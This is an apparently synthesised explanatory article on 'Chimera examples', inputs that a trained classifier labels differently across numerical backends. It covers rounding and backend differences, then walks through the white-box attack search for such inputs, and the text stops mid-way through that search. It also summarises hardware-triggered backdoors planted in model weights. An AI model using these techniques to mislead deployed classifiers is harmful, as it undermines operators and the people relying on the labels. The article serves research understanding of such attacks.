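# Chimera examples: inputs that one trained model classifies differently on different inference backends

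## What a Chimera example is

A Chimera example is an input to which one trained model gives different labels depending on the numerical library that does its arithmetic. The model's parameters stay the same, and the input is identical bit for bit. Only the library changes, sometimes along with the processor it runs on. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and constructed such inputs for image classifiers. Konrad Rieck, who heads the group, gives a simple illustration in *Even the smallest number can make a big difference*, an article from their Berlin institute, BIFOLD. He says the same image might be classified as a cat with an Intel library and as a dog with Nvidia's.

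Seeing how that can happen takes a little background on classifiers and rather more on rounding.

### Classifiers and backends

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a raw score, the logit, for every label and returning the label with the highest logit, an operation called argmax. For a photograph of a cat, the logits might be 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and −3.0 for truck, so the label is cat. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 1.5. If you gradually alter the photograph until the label switches to dog, you must pass a point where the cat and dog logits are equal and the margin is zero. The decision boundary is the set of all such points.

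Computing the logits consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. A typical layer of a network multiplies a table of learned weights by a list of incoming numbers, and each result is a sum of many products. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow pass this work to a backend, a library of fast routines for a particular kind of processor. Intel MKL runs on CPUs from Intel and other makers, Nvidia's cuBLAS runs on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), and Accelerate comes with Apple's macOS. Möller and colleagues compared these three with three open-source libraries, OpenBLAS, BLIS and Eigen. All six offer the same operations through a standard interface, BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms). Its specification defines the inputs and outputs of each operation but leaves the order of the steps to the implementer.

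In school arithmetic that freedom is harmless, because a sum comes out the same in any order. In a computer it may not.

### Rounding, ULPs and the order of addition

Computers usually store real numbers as floating-point numbers, or floats. Like a number in scientific notation, a float has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit float has 24 significant binary digits. Most real numbers cannot be stored exactly in this form. The standard tutorial, *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991), gives the example of 0.1, which lies strictly between two floats because its binary expansion never ends.

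The gap between one float and the next is called a unit in the last place, or ULP. Its size depends on the magnitude of the number. Between 1 and 2, consecutive 32-bit floats are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012. Just below 1 the gap is half as large, and around ten million it is 1. Researchers therefore often measure the difference between two floats in ULPs, so that they can compare differences between small numbers with differences between large ones.

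When the exact result of an addition falls between two floats, the processor normally rounds to the nearer one, so the error is at most half a ULP. If the result is exactly halfway between them, the processor chooses the one whose last binary digit is 0. This rule is called "ties to even" and is the default in IEEE 754, the standard that almost all processors follow.

Two machines that follow the standard therefore return the same bits for a single addition, as Goldberg explains. With three numbers, the result can depend on the order of addition, because the processor rounds the first sum before adding the third number. DePaul University's *Associativity* shows an extreme case with a = 2.718, b = 10³⁵ and c = −10³⁵. Computing (a + b) + c gives 0, because 2.718 is far smaller than half a ULP of 10³⁵ and is lost in the first rounding. Computing a + (b + c) gives 2.718, because the two huge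 numbers cancel first.

Ordinary numbers show the same effect on a smaller scale. NVIDIA's white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* adds three floats, a, b and c, that lie one ULP above 2, 1 and 8. On any CPU or GPU that supports the 32-bit format, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) give results near 11 that differ by one ULP. The white paper also compares ways of computing a sum of four products, including a simple loop and a method that adds the products in pairs and then adds the two results. Each method gives the same answer on every machine that follows the standard, but different methods may give different answers even when no chip is faulty.

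Small rounding errors can also add up. Whitehead's slides, *Floating Point and IEEE-754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs*, include a program that starts from 1 and adds one millionth a million times in 32-bit floats. It prints 1.9537 instead of 2. Between 1 and 2, these floats are spaced 2⁻²³ apart. One millionth is about 8.39 of these steps, and each addition rounds it to 8, losing about 0.39 of a step.

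Such gaps also arise in real libraries and hardware without anyone arranging them. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran the same short program on two Nvidia GPUs. The program squares ten thousand entries of 0.01 and adds the squares, which should give exactly 1. An A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, which are 1 and 16 ULPs below the true value. The results differed because libraries split large matrix products into blocks to suit the hardware, so the two GPUs grouped the terms differently.

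### The formal definition

Möller and colleagues treat one model run on n backends as n functions f₁, …, fₙ. Each takes a list of d floats and returns c logits, one per class. The functions' outputs can differ slightly in practice, although they would be identical in exact arithmetic.

The definition also needs a set S of feasible inputs, meaning those that the real input format allows. Software often scales the pixels of an image to numbers between 0 and 1. An 8-bit pixel then has 256 possible values, while the interval from 0 to 1 contains more than a billion 32-bit floats. For a bright pixel, the smallest permitted change is about 66,000 ULPs. An attacker who could choose any float could approach the decision boundary one ULP at a time, but one who must supply an actual image file is limited to these larger steps and needs an allowed image that the backends classify differently.

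On the feasible inputs each backend defines a labelling function

hᵢ(x) = argmaxₖ fᵢ(x)ₖ,

which returns the class k with the highest logit. A Chimera example is then an input x̄ such that

x̄ ∈ S and hᵢ(x̄) ≠ hⱼ(x̄) for all i ≠ j.

For an input to be a Chimera example, every pair of backends under comparison must return different labels. If five libraries return "truck" for an image and a sixth returns "car", the image is not a Chimera example for all six together, but it is one for the sixth library paired with any of the others. Since n backends need n different labels, a classifier with only two classes cannot have a Chimera example for three backends. Möller and colleagues show images with three different labels, but their systematic searches compare backends two at a time, where requiring every pair to disagree is the same as requiring at least one pair to disagree. The later backdoor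 paper studies a looser pattern called "one-vs-rest", in which one chosen GPU returns a wrong label and all the others keep the correct one.

The definition also does not depend on the true label. No two backends return the same label for a Chimera example, so at most one can be right, and all may be wrong. For example, one backend might classify a picture of a ship as a truck and another might classify it as a car. For each test image in the 2025 paper, Möller and colleagues gave the first backend the true class as its target and the second a random wrong class, which pushes the search towards inputs that one backend gets right and the other gets wrong. However, the search only tests whether an input meets the definition above, so a success does not guarantee that either label is correct.

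The definition treats each hᵢ as a function, so a backend has to return the same label whenever it receives the same input under the same settings. Möller and colleagues found that the GPU version of Apple's library did not behave deterministically, so they switched it off. They also fed the models one image at a time, because the number of images in a batch can change the arithmetic even within one library.

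The paper also uses the term "infeasible Chimera example" for any list of floats on which the two labels differ, without requiring that the input belong to S. Such an input cannot be stored as an ordinary image. Infeasible examples help map the neighbourhood of a genuine Chimera example, but the paper's success rates do not count them.

### A toy case with five pixels

A classifier small enough to check by hand illustrates the mechanism. It has two classes, and its input is five pixels, each either 0 or 1, so there are 32 feasible inputs. The logit of class A is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weight 1 on the first pixel and 2⁻²⁴ on each of the other four. The logit of class B is always 1 + 2⁻²³. Two backends run this model, both using 32-bit floats for all arithmetic. One backend adds the terms of class A's logit from left to right, and the other adds the four small terms before adding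 the first pixel's term.

When all five pixels are on, the first backend starts by computing 1 + 2⁻²⁴. This lies exactly halfway between the floats 1 and 1 + 2⁻²³, so it rounds to 1 under ties-to-even. The same thing happens three more times, so the logit of A ends at 1 and the label is B. The second backend first adds the four 2⁻²⁴ terms, which gives exactly 2⁻²². It then adds 1 to get 1 + 2⁻²², which is also a float. This exceeds the logit of B, so the label is A.

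| Input | Order of addition | Logit of A | Logit of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1,1) | left to right | 1 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | B |
| (1,1,1,1,1) | small terms first | 1 + 2⁻²² | 1 + 2⁻²³ | A |
| (1,0,0,0,0) | left to right | 1 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | B |
| (1,0,0,0,0) | small terms first | 1 | 1 + 2⁻²³ | B |

So (1,1,1,1,1) is a Chimera example for these two backends, but (1,0,0,0,0) is not. If the first pixel is off, A is close to zero and both backends return B. If the first pixel and three of the small ones are on, the second backend rounds 1 + 3·2⁻²⁴, which is again a halfway case, and this time ties to even rounds it up to 1 + 2⁻²². That gives four more Chimera examples, five in all. If the first pixel and two of the small ones are on, A and B tie exactly on the second backend. Whether these six inputs are Chimera examples depends on how the software breaks ties.

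The second backend happens to return the exact sum for the all-ones input, but an exact sum does not guarantee a correct label. If the picture belongs to class B, the less accurate sum gives the correct label. In a large network, neither backend's logits are likely to be exact.

This classifier is unrealistic, and its weights are rigged to make rounding matter. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents full-size networks that are also rigged, with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain orders of operations, and tests them on CPUs and GPUs with different batch sizes. Möller and colleagues had the harder task of finding Chimera examples for models that nobody had tampered with.

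### The margin condition

In the toy case, each label wins by a margin of only 2⁻²³. A small margin is expected, because if no logit for a given input differs by more than ε between two backends, they can return different labels only if the margin is at most 2ε.

Suppose the first backend returns class a and the second returns a different class b. Then a's lead over b, meaning the logit of a minus the logit of b, is at least zero on the first backend and at most zero on the second. Each logit changes by at most ε between the backends, so the lead can shrink by at most 2ε and must be at most 2ε on the first backend. The margin on the first backend is a's lead over its closest rival, which cannot be larger than its lead over b, so the margin is also at most 2ε. Swapping the two backends gives the same bound for the second.

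The total shift equals a's lead on the first backend plus b's lead on the second, so the two margins sum to at most 2ε. The margin is therefore ε or smaller on at least one backend.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, prove the 2ε condition for text classifiers when the serving setup changes, along with a matching condition for probabilities. They recorded 375 label changes on film reviews after switching to a less precise number format, and all of them satisfied the probability condition. They rightly call this a consistency check, since a proven condition could hardly have failed. *FragileFlow* (2026) contains essentially the same proof for logit shifts caused by a changed input, so the argument does not depend on what causes the shift.

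The bound can be loose because it allows for the worst case, in which both logits move by the maximum amount in opposite directions. In the toy case only A's logit moves, by 2⁻²², but the condition allows a margin of up to 2⁻²¹, four times the actual margin. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) use a sharper criterion for language models run in two different 16-bit formats. Under this criterion, the output changes when another logit gains on the leading logit by more than the initial gap between them. For the all-ones input, A starts 2⁻²³ behind B and gains 2⁻²² on it, so the label changes.

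A small margin is necessary for the backends to disagree, but it is not sufficient. The input (1,0,0,0,0) has a margin of 2⁻²³ on both backends, the same as the all-ones input, and both backends return B for it. A Chimera example must lie close to the decision boundary and also have rounding errors that push the logits in the right direction, so a search for one has to do more than reach the boundary.

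### How it differs from an ordinary adversarial example

The term "adversarial inputs" in the 2025 paper's title recalls the older and much better-known adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that the network labels a wombat after the addition of noise invisible to humans.

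Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples arise when many small changes to an input add up. If every pixel in a weighted sum changes by a tiny amount δ, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, all the changes push the sum the same way. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the sum moves by δ·m·n, so with enough pixels, changes too small to notice individually produce a large change in the result. This does not depend on rounding and would happen in exact arithmetic, with one model on one machine.

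A Chimera example requires at least two backends that classify the same input differently. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, it does not have to be a slightly altered version of an original image. An image can still be both. If it differs imperceptibly from a photograph of a dog, and one backend labels it "dog" while another labels it "cat", it is a Chimera example for the pair and an ordinary adversarial example for the second backend.

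Most ordinary adversarial examples are not Chimera examples because they do not meet the margin condition. They can lie far beyond the decision boundary. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answer. The tiny differences between 32-bit backends cannot change such a confident prediction. At a near-tie, by contrast, the leading class can have barely more than half of the probability. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change end up near the boundary, but even they seldom produce Chimera examples. Möller and colleagues tried one such attack, and it succeeded in at most 1.76% of attempts in any setting.

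Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that different models often misclassify the same adversarial example, even when their architectures and training data differ. An attacker can therefore prepare an input on one model and use it against another. By contrast, a Chimera example is of interest only because its label changes between backends, even though they compute almost identical functions.

A Chimera example also differs from a backdoor, where the attacker changes the model. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues pick an input and then adjust the model's parameters until two GPUs return different labels for it. With a Chimera example, the attacker can change only the input, and the model stays as its owner trained it.

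## Why backends return different numbers for the same input

Every Chimera example depends on a small shift in the logits between backends. The shift begins with the BLAS specification, which, as Möller and colleagues quote it, allows "any algorithm that produces results close enough to the usual algorithms" in textbooks. Implementers use this freedom to make their libraries fast. Which algorithm is fast depends on the processor's memory, instructions and number of cores, so libraries written for different hardware add the same numbers in different orders.

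### One matrix multiplication, step by step

Suppose a backend has to multiply two 3000 × 3000 matrices, A and B. The result C has nine million entries, and each is a sum of 3000 products:

C[i,j] = A[i,1]·B[1,j] + A[i,2]·B[2,j] + … + A[i,3000]·B[3000,j].

A simple program would compute one entry at a time, adding from left to right, but it would be very slow because the processor would mostly wait for numbers from main memory. Fast libraries instead cut A and B into blocks that fit in the cache, a small, much faster memory on the processor chip, and use each block many times before fetching the next. On an Intel Xeon Gold processor, for example, OpenBLAS uses blocks of 1024 × 1024 numbers.

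A kernel, a low-level routine written for one kind of processor, then multiplies the blocks. The OpenBLAS kernel for that processor computes a 16 × 4 tile of entries at a time. It uses SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once.

Each pair of blocks supplies only part of the sum for an entry, so the backend has to add up partial sums as it goes. If p₁ to p₃₀₀₀ are the products for one entry, blocks of 1024 give

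(p₁ + … + p₁₀₂₄) + (p₁₀₂₅ + … + p₂₀₄₈) + (p₂₀₄₉ + … + p₃₀₀₀).

A backend with blocks of 512 has six groups instead of three. It rounds different intermediate results, so the last digits of the entry can change.

Kernels can also differ inside a group. Some keep several running sums and combine them at the end, and some use a fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds once when computing a·b + c, instead of once after the multiplication and again after the addition. The grouping also depends on the number of cores if several cores share the sum for one entry of C, but not if each core computes its own entries.

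The program from the last section that adds ten thousand squares of 0.01 isolates the effect of grouping. All the products are equal, so merely swapping them would not change the sum, but the A100 and H100 results differ by 15 ULPs.

The usual size of such gaps is harder to determine. Möller and colleagues (2025) report deviations of about 6·10⁻¹⁰ between backends for the product of two 1000 × 1000 matrices of random numbers between 0 and 1. They do not state the measure, but it cannot be the plain difference between two typical entries. Each entry is a sum of 1000 products that average 1/4, so a typical entry is near 250, where 32-bit floats are about 1.5·10⁻⁵ apart. Two backends that disagree on such an entry must differ by at least that much, which is about 25,000 times the reported figure. A mean squared difference would fit, since the square root of 6·10⁻¹⁰ is about 2.4·10⁻⁵, or 1.6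 steps between floats, but this is only a guess.

### Convolutions

Many image classifiers consist mostly of convolutional layers. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds the products. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) describes four ways to compute this. The most direct uses nested loops. Another copies patches of the image into a large matrix and performs an ordinary matrix multiplication. A third uses the Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a multiplication at each frequency. The fourth, Winograd's algorithm, needs fewer multiplications because it combines inputs and weights beforehand.

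A one-dimensional case shows how Winograd's algorithm changes the rounding. Take four pixels, d₀ to d₃, and a filter with three weights, g₀ to g₂. The layer needs two outputs:

y₀ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ and y₁ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂.

Computed directly, they take six multiplications. Winograd's algorithm needs only four, apart from halving and combining the weights, which a program can do once in advance:

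m₁ = (d₀ − d₂)g₀
m₂ = (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2
m₃ = (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2
m₄ = (d₁ − d₃)g₂

Then y₀ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and y₁ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄. In exact arithmetic, these equal the outputs of the direct method. The product d₂g₀, for instance, appears in m₁ with a minus sign and in m₂ + m₃ with a plus sign, so it cancels out of y₀. With floats, the processor rounds m₁, m₂ and m₃ before adding them, so the cancellation may leave a small error that the direct method would not produce.

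No method is fastest for every layer, so on a GPU, TensorFlow times the available methods on random data just before the first run and uses the fastest for each layer. Schlögl and colleagues recorded these choices for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on two Nvidia GPUs, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070. The GPUs used the same methods for the first 15 convolutions. For the next one, they used different variants of matrix multiplication but got identical results. For the last three, the GTX 1650 used Winograd's algorithm while the RTX 2070 used matrix multiplication, and their outputs differed.

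In PyTorch, the choice of BLAS library does not necessarily affect convolutions. Möller and colleagues inspected PyTorch's code and found that all the CPU backends appeared to share one default convolution routine, while the CUDA backend for Nvidia GPUs had its own. If so, two CPU backends would differ only in the network's dense layers, which are plain matrix multiplications, while a CPU and a GPU would also differ in the convolutions.

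### Groups of processors with identical outputs

Results can vary between processors even when the software stays the same. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, ran three image classifiers in TensorFlow on nine machines with Intel or AMD processors and grouped the machines whose outputs matched bit for bit. The machines fell into four groups for the smallest classifier and six for each of the two larger ones. Two machines with closely related Intel processors always matched.

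Without its convolutional layers, the smallest classifier gave the same results on all nine machines. This is only weak evidence that ordinary matrix multiplication is safe, because the test covered one framework and one small network. Möller and colleagues later changed the library instead of the processor and found Chimera examples for a network with no convolutional layers.

In another experiment in the 2021 paper, Schlögl and colleagues separated the plan of a calculation from the hardware that carries it out. They used TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices, which can save its plan of operations for later use. They generated plans on three machines and ran each plan on all three. Each plan gave the same bits on every machine, but plans from different machines mostly gave different bits, even when run on the same machine. At least in this case, the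 differences came from how the software had adapted the calculation to each processor rather than from the processors' arithmetic.

The 2023 study extended the comparison to 75 platforms, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs. All ran TensorFlow 2.5.0 in the same software container. Schlögl and colleagues found up to 26 different outputs for a single model and input. The CPU platforms alone formed between 3 and 16 groups, depending on the model.

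To look for the cause on CPUs, they ran ResNet-18 on dual-core machines in Google's cloud and listed the special instructions that each processor supported. The machines formed five groups, which matched differences in SIMD support:

| Processors | Distinguishing SIMD support |
|---|---|
| Intel Sandy Bridge, Ivy Bridge | no 256-bit AVX2 instructions |
| Intel Haswell, Broadwell | AVX2 |
| Intel Skylake, Cascade Lake | 512-bit instructions |
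| Intel Ice Lake | further 512-bit instructions |
| AMD Rome, Milan | AVX2 and some AMD-specific instructions |

A wider instruction can keep more running sums in parallel, which changes how the terms of a long sum are grouped. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since each processor generation introduces many features together, and Schlögl and colleagues note that AMD's processors may differ for more general reasons. Cascade Lake's results do support the explanation. This processor has extra instructions designed for neural networks, but its output matched Skylake's, presumably because this version of TensorFlow did not use those instructions.

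The number of groups also depended on the number of cores: five with two cores, four with four or eight, and three with 16 or more. Schlögl and colleagues explain that when more cores share the work, each core's portion can become too small for the widest instructions, so newer processors use the same routines as older ones. In the full results, however, Skylake machines with two, four and eight cores gave three different outputs for ResNet-18. Moving a model to a larger virtual machine can therefore change its output even if the processor generation stays the same.

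### Accelerator generations

Modern GPUs add another source of difference, because part of the order of addition is built into the chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how this works on Nvidia GPUs. Their tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices, add several products at once in an arrangement that software cannot change. On an A100 working in a 16-bit format, each step adds eight products to a running total, and one instruction chains two such steps. Other GPU generations use different arrangements. Software determines the rest of the order, through choices such as tile size and how the tiles' results are combined.

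The tensor core also adds numbers differently from IEEE 754 arithmetic, which rounds after every addition. It instead aligns the products to the largest one, discards the bits that fall outside a fixed window (26 bits on the A100), and adds what remains as integers. The result therefore depends on the relative sizes of the numbers in each step.

Backends can also differ in how they compute exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, which language models and many classifiers use. The IEEE 754 standard leaves exponentials to the implementer, and Nvidia GPUs have special units that approximate all three functions with lookup tables. Cankaya found that these units' results could be up to 2 ULPs away from the correctly rounded value. The tables vary between architectures, so two GPUs can return different exponentials for the same number.

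Manufacturing faults do not appear to cause the differences, since separate A100 cards gave Cankaya identical outputs. The software version can matter more than the card. On A100s, he found that a language model's internal activations were identical under versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for GPUs, but showed relative differences of 1 to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1. He attributes the differences to changes in cuBLAS that led it to use different kernels.

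Even a single chip can return different numbers depending on its mode. Möller and colleagues compared an ordinary A100 with one running in Multi-Instance GPU mode, which uses a virtualisation layer to let users share the chip. The outputs were bit-identical on ResNet, but on some other models they differed enough for a backdoor to distinguish the two modes.

### Batch size

Servers often process several inputs together as a batch, which can change the result for each one. When a language model serves a single request, many of its matrix multiplications have only one row of inputs, and computing each output entry on a separate part of the GPU would leave much of the chip idle. A library can fill the chip by cutting each long sum into pieces, computing the pieces at the same time and then adding the partial results. Engineers call this split-K, where K is the length of the sum. *CoRun* (2026),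 a paper on repeatable inference for language models, contrasts this case with a batch of four, which has enough rows to occupy the GPU, so splitting only adds work. A library that adapts to both cases groups the sum for the same row differently depending on the batch size.

Changing the batch size often changes the numerical result for the same input. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a test of cuBLAS on six matrix shapes and three GPUs (an A100, an H100 and an L40S), which compared the first row's result at twelve batch sizes, from 1 to 64, with its result when processed alone. The result differed at eleven of the twelve sizes for every shape on every GPU. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, cuBLAS cannot guarantee the same result at every batch size, and the model's developers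 wrote their own kernels instead.

Batch size affects complete models less uniformly than single multiplications. When Cankaya varied it in two widely used inference programs, some neighbouring sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical outputs. Batch size made no difference while a model was reading a prompt of more than about 4000 tokens (words or word fragments). He explains that a long prompt provides enough rows to fill the GPU, so the library uses the same kernels at every batch size. In his tests, the number of other requests in the batch could affect the result, but their content never did.

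### Variation between runs on one platform

Schlögl and colleagues distinguish deterministic inference, which always gives the same output for the same model and input on one platform, from consistent inference, which gives the same output on all platforms. Their CPU results were deterministic but not consistent, which is the combination a Chimera example relies on. Each machine repeated its own output exactly, but outputs differed between machines.

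GPUs were less reliable. Of 99 combinations of GPU, model and image, 39 gave varying outputs over repeated runs. A V100's outputs varied for all nine combinations of model and image, while a GTX 1650's varied for none.

The main cause was the timing test TensorFlow uses to choose a convolution method. It times each method only once, so a brief delay in the computer's memory or data connections can change which method it chooses. In 33 sessions with the same model and image, a P100 followed six different sequences of methods and produced four different outputs. The arithmetic within each method is not random, but different methods perform different calculations.

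Atomic additions are a more direct source of variation. Many GPU threads add their partial results to one shared total, each as soon as its result is ready. The order of the additions depends on which threads finish first, and that can change from run to run even when the program and batch stay the same. Modern language models seldom use atomic additions when generating text, according to *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on automatically written GPU kernels. Cankaya's measurements support this. With the hardware, software and batch size held constant, repeated runs gave bit-identical results except for some models with weights compressed to integers. He traced the variation in one of these, Qwen3-8B, to a kernel with atomic additions. Another kernel for the same compression format gave repeatable results.

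Batch effects can look random to someone using a public service. The service may process the same request alone one time and with seven others the next, and the user cannot tell which happened. If the operator records the batch size, the calculation becomes repeatable.

### Number formats

It would be natural to expect that more digits always bring platforms closer together. The 2023 study did not find such a simple pattern. Schlögl and colleagues converted trained models to 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit floats and ran them on 14 CPU platforms. They counted the distinct outputs, and their supplement gives the results for two further models:

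| Model | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| ResNet-50, photographs of weeds | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The 64-bit results vary less because the weights were originally 32-bit numbers. After conversion, their extra digits are all zeros, which leaves room to do more of the additions exactly. The 16-bit results vary less because rounding to so few digits often turns two slightly different numbers into the same one.

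Rounding to a lower-precision format can remove a small difference between platforms, but it can also make the difference much larger. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, its values are 2⁻⁷ (about 0.0078) apart, which is 65,536 times the spacing of 32-bit floats. GPUs commonly add the products in 32-bit precision and then round the sum to bfloat16. The halfway point between 1 and the next bfloat16 value, 1.0078125, is 1.00390625. If one platform gets 1.0039062 and another gets 1.0039064, the first rounds to 1 and the second to 1.0078125, so a difference of one or two 32-bit steps becomes a full bfloat16 step.

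The number of distinct outputs therefore does not reliably indicate how much they differ. In Cankaya's tests on language models, number format and compression affected the activations most, followed by the implementation of attention (the operation that combines information from different tokens) and then the GPU model. Batch size had less effect. He presents this only as a rough ranking.

### How differences grow from layer to layer

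Each layer of a deep network passes its output to the next, so an early rounding difference enters later calculations, which can enlarge or remove it. Schlögl and colleagues recorded the outputs of all 60 layers of their ResNet-18, counting activation and normalisation steps as separate layers. Outputs already differed between platforms after the first convolution, and the number of distinct outputs generally rose from there. Between convolutions, the network applies an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two platforms give slightly different negative numbers, ReLU removes the difference. One later convolution reduced the number of distinct outputs, apparently because earlier deviations cancelled.

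In tests of single convolutions ranging from a thousand to a hundred million multiplications, the platforms shared fewer leading binary digits as the layer grew. This measure tracks only the worst entry in the output, and it can exaggerate the difference. For example, 2 and the float just below it are one step apart but have completely different fractional digits.

In language models, the difference grows more steadily. *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) ran the language model Qwen3-4B in bfloat16 on 23 platforms, including Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs, server CPUs from several makers and Apple computers. Each layer of this kind of model adds its result to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. For 500 prompts, the study measured the distance between these lists on each pair of platforms. Most pairs already differed at layer zero, the first layer measured, and the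 distance grew with each layer after that. Since the model keeps adding to the same list, nothing removes an early difference as directly as ReLU can. Part of the growth may also come from scale, because the numbers in the residual stream usually get larger with depth and the study measured absolute distance.

Only two of the 253 possible pairs, one of Intel Xeon processors and one of AMD EPYC processors, remained indistinguishable on average. None of these four processors has built-in support for bfloat16, so their software imitates it with 32-bit arithmetic. Alibaba's Yitian-710 and Amazon's Graviton 4, which are based on related Arm designs, came close to matching.

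The result does not isolate the effect of hardware, since some platforms ran the inference program vLLM and others ran the Transformers library. The Apple results show how much the choice between CPU and GPU can matter within a single computer. Loose and colleagues got identical outputs from the CPUs of four Apple computers with M1, M2, M2 Pro and M4 chips, but could tell all four apart by their GPU outputs. Some of that difference may be variation between runs, since Möller and colleagues found in their own tests that Apple's GPU routines were non-deterministic.

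None of these measurements shows which layer is responsible when a label changes. Möller and colleagues investigated this by splitting one model between two GPUs. They ran the first i layers on one GPU, copied the intermediate result to the other and ran the remaining layers there. They then repeated the test for every value of i. If the first GPU returns class a and the second returns class b, they track

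δ(i) = logit of a − logit of b.

δ is negative at i = 0, where the whole model runs on the second GPU, and positive when every layer runs on the first. The change from δ(i − 1) to δ(i) measures the effect of moving layer i from the second GPU to the first.

In ResNet and EfficientNet, another convolutional classifier, no single layer caused the difference between backends. δ rose and fell from layer to layer like a random walk and sometimes crossed zero. In a random walk, many steps cancel, so n independent shifts of typical size s add up to about s·√n. A hundred such layers would therefore shift δ roughly ten times as much as one layer.

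The results were different for a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In the individual models shown, most of the difference between an A100 and an H100 came from the first layer, which converts the patches into numbers and is the model's only convolution. This is not entirely consistent with the paper's averages over many models, which show no measurable difference in that convolution between the H100 and either the A100 or the A40. The first layer may therefore be the main source of the difference only in some models or on some pairs of GPUs.

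All the models in this experiment contained the backdoors described earlier, so the traces do not show how large the shifts are in an ordinary model. They do show that small deviations can change the label when two classes are nearly tied. On the GPU pairs where the vision transformer's convolution made no measurable difference, the deviations in its other layers were enough to change it, and the attack succeeded as often as before.

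## How a Chimera example is constructed

Standard attack methods can move an input close to the decision boundary, but they don't check whether the backends disagree there. Möller and colleagues designed a search that uses several backends at once to find inputs they classify differently.

### The assumed attacker

The attacker has a copy of the model and can run it on every backend under comparison. On each one, the attacker can read the logits and intermediate results and compute gradients. Security researchers call this white-box access. A gradient lists how quickly a model output changes as each pixel gets brighter, so it shows which small changes to an image would raise or lower that output fastest. Even with this access, the attacker never sees the exact logits, because every calculation runs on some backend and picks up that backend's rounding errors.

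Möller and colleagues consider organisations that run one model in several configurations, such as on development and production systems, or on a server and a phone. They concede that attackers will not always have full access, but they assume it partly to test their defence against a strong attacker. They do not expect keeping the backend secret to help much, because few operators treat that choice as confidential and anyone can look up which backends a standard framework supports.

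The success rates below therefore apply to an attacker who can test every candidate on all the backends before using it, not to someone who can only send images to a service and read the labels.

### Two obstacles

An ordinary adversarial attack follows a gradient. To get a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", an attacker computes how each pixel affects the dog score, changes all the pixels slightly to raise that score, and repeats. The obvious counterpart for Chimera examples would be to follow the gradient of the difference between two backends' logits until the difference is large enough to change a label.

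The attacker has no usable gradient for that difference. Frameworks compute gradients by applying the rules of calculus to the model's formula, which is the same on every backend. In the five-pixel classifier from the first section, for example, the gradient of class A's logit is the list of weights, whatever order the backend adds in. For the all-ones input, the two backends' logits differ by 2⁻²², but their gradients are identical, so the computed gradient of the difference is zero for every pixel. In a real network the gradients may differ slightly, but mostly because each has its own rounding errors.

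Möller and colleagues faced the same problem in their later work on backdoors. They got around it by moving the decision boundary to the input instead of moving the input to the boundary.

The other obstacle is that 8-bit images are coarse. Changing one pixel by a single grey level can move the margin, which is one class's lead over the other, by far more than the backends differ. Suppose the margins of the allowed images near the boundary are spread evenly between −0.001 and 0.001, and the backends disagree only within a band 0.000001 wide. Then only one in 2000 of these images is a Chimera example.

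But there are many such images to try. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3072 values, and changing just two of them by one grey level each, up or down, gives almost 19 million different images.

### The search, step by step

Möller and colleagues start from an ordinary test image and spend 2000 steps on a single backend, moving the image towards the decision boundary much as a standard adversarial attack would. The main search then uses all n backends for up to 3000 steps. Each backend i has a different target label yᵢ. For a photograph of a cat and two backends, the targets might be "cat" for the first and "dog" for the second.

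The search keeps an unrounded copy of the image, xₖ, whose pixels can be any 32-bit floats between 0 and 1. A function q turns this copy into the nearest 8-bit image, x̄ₖ = q(xₖ). Each step then works as follows:

1. Round xₖ to get x̄ₖ.
2. Run x̄ₖ on every backend. If all the labels differ, stop and return x̄ₖ, which is a Chimera example.
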